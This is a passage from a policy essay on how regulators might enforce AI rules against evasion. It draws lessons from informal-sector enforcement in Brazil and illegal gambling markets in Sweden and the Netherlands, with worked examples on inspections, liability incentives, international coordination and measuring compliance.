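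Those customers may then leave. In the earlier example, a company gained 70 from complying and 65 from using an unapproved alternative. If monitoring lowers the value of the compliant system by 10 because the company's clients dislike having a host read their files, the company gains only 60 by complying and switches. Law firms and clinics would have a particularly strong reason to move confidential work to their own machines, where regulators would see less than before.

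A regulator could limit these problems by requiring hosts to check who their business customers are and keep basic account records, but to hand over the content of requests only for a specific investigation. This would miss customers who lie about what they do, but it would expose far fewer people. A regulator who received a complaint about an employer could still find out which host to ask.

### Customers who demand proof

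Registered Brazilian firms prefer registered suppliers because of a tax credit, and AI customers could similarly push their suppliers to follow the rules. A public hospital could buy only from suppliers that prove they comply. An insurer could refuse to cover discrimination claims against an employer that uses a hiring tool that hasn't been assessed.

Suppose a supplier sells a hiring tool to ten employers for €20,000 a year each. Complying with the law would cost it €50,000 a year, and it expects to pay an average of €10,000 a year in fines if it doesn't comply, so it saves €40,000 a year by breaking the law. If three of the ten employers are public bodies that demand proof of compliance, breaking the law also costs it €60,000 a year in sales, so it complies. The other seven employers will probably get the compliant version too, because maintaining two versions is expensive. If only one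 employer demanded proof, the supplier would give up that €20,000 sale and keep breaking the law.

Buyers don't automatically put this pressure on suppliers. ATG found that 14 of the 20 most-visited unlicensed gambling sites in Sweden used the same platform suppliers as licensed operators. The licensed operators could have refused to buy from companies that also supply their illegal rivals, but evidently many didn't. Kansspelautoriteit planned to focus more in 2026 on companies that supply games to illegal sites. Brazilian firms get money back when they choose a registered supplier, whereas an employer that insists on a compliant hiring tool may just pay more for it. Governments can insist on compliant tools in their own purchasing, but private buyers need a reason to do so, such as cheaper insurance.

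The proof may also be weak. Suppliers of hiring and credit tools generally assess their own systems under the EU's rules, so a customer who asks for proof may receive only the supplier's own declaration. Insurers have a stronger reason to check closely because they pay if something goes wrong. But they need a record of past claims to set prices, and that record is still short for most AI uses.

Some AI use has no business customer who could object to it. A job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software and often doesn't know what it is. An employer that builds its own ranking tool on a downloaded model also has no supplier to question, although its insurer could still ask about the tool.

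### Inspecting companies that could comply

Inspections brought some Brazilian shops into the formal sector when free registration didn't. Ideally, inspectors would visit companies that break the rules for profit and leave alone those that would go out of business if they complied.

Regulators struggle to tell the two groups apart because they can't easily see things like how much a company earns from its AI system or what compliance would cost it. A company that can afford to comply also has an incentive to say it can't. Size is a useful but imperfect clue, since a three-person agency might earn a lot from its hiring tool while a large charity earns nothing from its own.

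Suppose 100 recruitment agencies use unassessed tools, and 40 of them could afford to comply. An inspector visits the agencies that seem able to afford it, and this judgement is right 70% of the time for both groups. The inspector then visits 46 agencies, of which 28 can afford to comply and 18 can't, and misses another 12 that can. If agencies learn that inspectors use size as a clue, some will split into smaller companies, and the inspector's judgement will become less accurate.

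Inspectors could get round this by letting each company either comply within six months without a fine or stop using AI for that task. Companies that earn enough from the tool to pay for compliance will keep it, and the others will give it up. Giving it up may do less damage than closing an unregistered shop, because a small recruitment agency can go back to reading applications itself. But inspectors in Belo Horizonte later found that some shops they had closed had reopened, and a company can start using a chatbot again in seconds, so the choice will have little effect unless inspectors return to check.

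Inspectors could also decide which companies to visit by how many people each might harm, which is often easier to judge than what each can afford. They should visit an agency that ranks 50,000 applicants a year before one that ranks 50, even if the smaller one is richer. Many small breaches would go uninspected, which is reasonable if each affects few people. But this approach would be a mistake for uses where a single breach can do great damage, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack.

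### Making compliance worth having

Governments can also reward compliance, for example with protection from lawsuits. Suppose compliance costs an employer €30,000 a year and its expected fine for breaking the law is €15,000. It also faces a 2% chance each year of losing a €1 million discrimination case, an expected cost of €20,000. If complying made no difference to the lawsuit, the employer would save €15,000 by breaking the law. If complying protected the employer completely, it would save €5,000 by doing so. If complying only halved the expected cost of lawsuits, breaking the law would still be cheaper.

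Complete protection from liability for compliant employers would hurt the people the AI rule is supposed to protect, because an applicant whom a compliant system wrongly rejected would get no compensation. Courts could instead presume that a compliant employer took reasonable care, but let the applicant prove otherwise. This weaker protection is worth less to employers, so fewer would comply to get it.

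Liability protection is also least valuable as a reward to the companies that are best at hiding their AI use. If applicants never find out that an employer used AI, they are unlikely to sue over it, so the employer gains little from the protection. Liability protection therefore works better if companies must also tell people when AI has helped to make a decision about them.

Protection from liability is useful to a company only if it would otherwise be liable. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can make companies that deploy modified models liable for the harm they cause. A company that downloads and alters a model could therefore face claims that it might have avoided by staying with a supplier's product. This gives businesses a reason to be careful, but Gomes says it does little about people who misuse AI without a commercial motive.

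Recent US proposals would add liability for AI developers and limit their market access. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Compliance would give them access to the American market, which is worth far more to most developers than protection from a lawsuit.

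A foreign lab that gives its model away has little need for market access. If the approval rule delayed American rivals by several months, it could even help such a lab.

### How much should countries coordinate?

National regulators struggle to enforce their rules against companies that operate from abroad. Michel Groothuizen, chair of the Dutch gambling regulator Kansspelautoriteit, wants a European approach to illegal gambling because the operators and their infrastructure are international, as Driessen (2026) reports in *Groothuizen pleit na commissiedebat voor Europese aanpak illegaal gokken*. AI regulators in the EU already share a law that gambling regulators lack, because the AI Act covers users and providers in every member state. But AI regulators would still need help from countries outside the EU to investigate a provider with no European office.

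In November 2026 the British government proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to negotiate during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. If countries shared incident reports, a regulator in Italy might learn that an offshore service had already caused harm in Brazil. But common principles wouldn't by themselves let that regulator fine the service or shut it down.

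Gomes goes further and argues for an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison works better for chips than for models, because inspectors can count chips and check where they are, somewhat as they do with uranium, but nobody can count the downloaded copies of a model.

Governments can also tolerate some evasion. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a sequence in which a government makes a rule, companies comply or evade it, and the government then either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. If many countries tolerate some evasion, this can lead to what they call "benign fragmentation", in which each country keeps the rules its citizens want and companies can still work across borders. They think this works well when compliance is fairly cheap and companies don't depend heavily on selling one product everywhere.

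Because enforcement is expensive, regulators have reason to tolerate some violations. Suppose it costs €500,000 to pursue an offshore hiring service. If the service has ranked 300 local applicants at an average harm of €100 each, pursuing it would prevent only €30,000 of harm. If it has ranked 30,000, the harm is €3 million and the case is worth bringing. A regulator that ignores the small service still has to monitor it, because a service that undercuts its compliant rivals may grow quickly.

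Tolerance makes less sense when the harm crosses borders. If a country lets employers use a crude hiring tool, most of the people the tool treats unfairly live there and can press their own government to change the rule. But if it lets a company sell an AI system that breaks into computers, the victims could be anywhere, and strict rules in every other country won't protect them. Governments therefore have more to gain from agreeing on rules for cyberattacks than on rules for hiring.

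Countries may not manage to harmonise their AI rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect them to cooperate selectively while protecting their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data. They also warn that common rules could be weak if companies have the most influence over them. Harmonisation has worked in merger control, where countries made their review procedures more alike because a single authority's veto could be so costly. But authorities learn about mergers because companies have to notify them, and they get no such notice from a company that wants to evade an AI rule.

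### Measuring what stays in the formal channel

A regulator needs to know whether its enforcement is working. Gambling authorities track the share of play that stays with licensed operators. Spelinspektionen, Sweden's gambling regulator, put the share at 84% of spending in 2025 for the part of the market open to competition. It was 85% in 2024 and well below 50% before Sweden reformed its licensing in 2019.

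The 84% is the average of two quite different estimates. One comes from a survey that asked people how much they had staked the last time they gambled and whether the site had a licence. It also asked for the site's name, because people are often unsure about the licence. The other estimate is based on visits to licensed sites and to the unlicensed sites the regulator has found, excluding sites where people gamble with video game items. It assumes a visit to an unlicensed site brings in as much money as a visit to a licensed one, which may not be true.

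The Dutch figures differ even more, mainly because they measure different things. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026) gives one share for players and another for revenue (the money players lose). Evans's *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (2026) gives a later revenue figure.

| Country and period | What it measures | Licensed share |
|---|---|---|
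| Sweden, 2025 | Spending, from a survey | 89% |
| Sweden, 2025 | Spending, from web traffic | 78% |
| Netherlands, second half of 2025 | Players | 91% or 95%, depending on how one counts people who use both kinds of site |
| Netherlands, second half of 2025 | Revenue | 53% |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Revenue, later estimate | 59% |

In the Netherlands, a small group of people seems to account for nearly half of online gambling losses. About 50,000 people a month used illegal sites in late 2025, including those who also used legal ones. If illegal sites took 47% of all revenue, these people lost an average of about €1,800 a month there, compared with about €200 per person on licensed sites. The Dutch gambling regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, also thinks illegal players lose considerably more on average, but a ninefold difference suggests that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

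Both estimates have weaknesses. The estimate of player numbers comes from software on the devices of about 6,000 volunteers, only about 300 of whom gamble online. The estimate of illegal revenue is based on how often people search for each site on Google. A spike in searches for three illegal operators made the illegal market seem to quadruple within months and then halve. Kansspelautoriteit suspects that someone manipulated the searches, and it removed the three operators from the data.

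The revenue figures also change a lot after publication. Kansspelautoriteit (2026) put the licensed share for the first half of 2025 at 49% in its annual report and raised the figure to 56% a few months later. A politician who saw only the first number could have concluded that most of the money had left the licensed market.

For AI, a regulator would first have to choose a task, such as ranking job applicants, and then measure the share of AI-ranked applicants who were ranked by a compliant system. Counting employers instead could be badly misleading. Suppose 95 employers use compliant tools to rank 200 applicants each, and five use unassessed tools to rank 5,000 each. Then 95% of employers use compliant tools, but those tools rank only 43% of applicants (19,000 out of 44,000).

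The regulator would also have to decide what counts as ranking. In Sweden, licensed sites receive 73% of visits excluding sites where people gamble with video game items, and 61% including them. The AI figure could change just as much depending on whether it includes recruiters who occasionally ask a general chatbot for its opinion of an applicant.

Web traffic data could help measure the use of offshore services, but it would miss models that run on a company's own server. Random inspections would cover both. If inspectors visited 400 randomly chosen employers and found 48 using unassessed ranking tools, the regulator could estimate that about 12% of employers use them, give or take 3 percentage points. The true share would be somewhat higher if some employers hid their tools well. Inspectors who choose their targets by risk would find more breaches per visit, but their results wouldn't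 represent employers as a whole, so a regulator could set aside some visits for the random sample.

Even a perfectly measured compliant share wouldn't show how much use a rule had displaced. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 uses are compliant, and 300 of those stop after a new rule. The compliant share falls from 90% to 86%, although nobody has moved to an informal channel. The regulator therefore has to track the number of uses as well as the share, and find out why people left. When Spelinspektionen asked players why they had used an unlicensed gambling site, the most common specific reason was that they had signed up to a national register that blocks them from licensed ones. It received only 53 answers, so the ranking is uncertain. But a regulator wouldn't want to win those players back by abolishing the register, which exists to protect them.

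The Dutch government has begun to track whether gamblers move to illegal sites after it raised the gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), a joint project with the finance ministry, covers the illegal market, tax revenue and contributions to charity. The effect of the tax is hard to isolate because new player-protection rules, including deposit limits, had started only three months before the first increase. Average losses per player on licensed sites fell from €160 a month in early 2024 to €124 in late 2025. Some of that fall may be due to the rules protecting players as intended, and some to heavy gamblers moving to illegal sites.

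European AI regulators still have time to do better, because the high-risk duties for hiring and credit don't begin until December 2027. A first count of applicants and borrowers would have to happen before then, ideally before companies start changing their systems to prepare.
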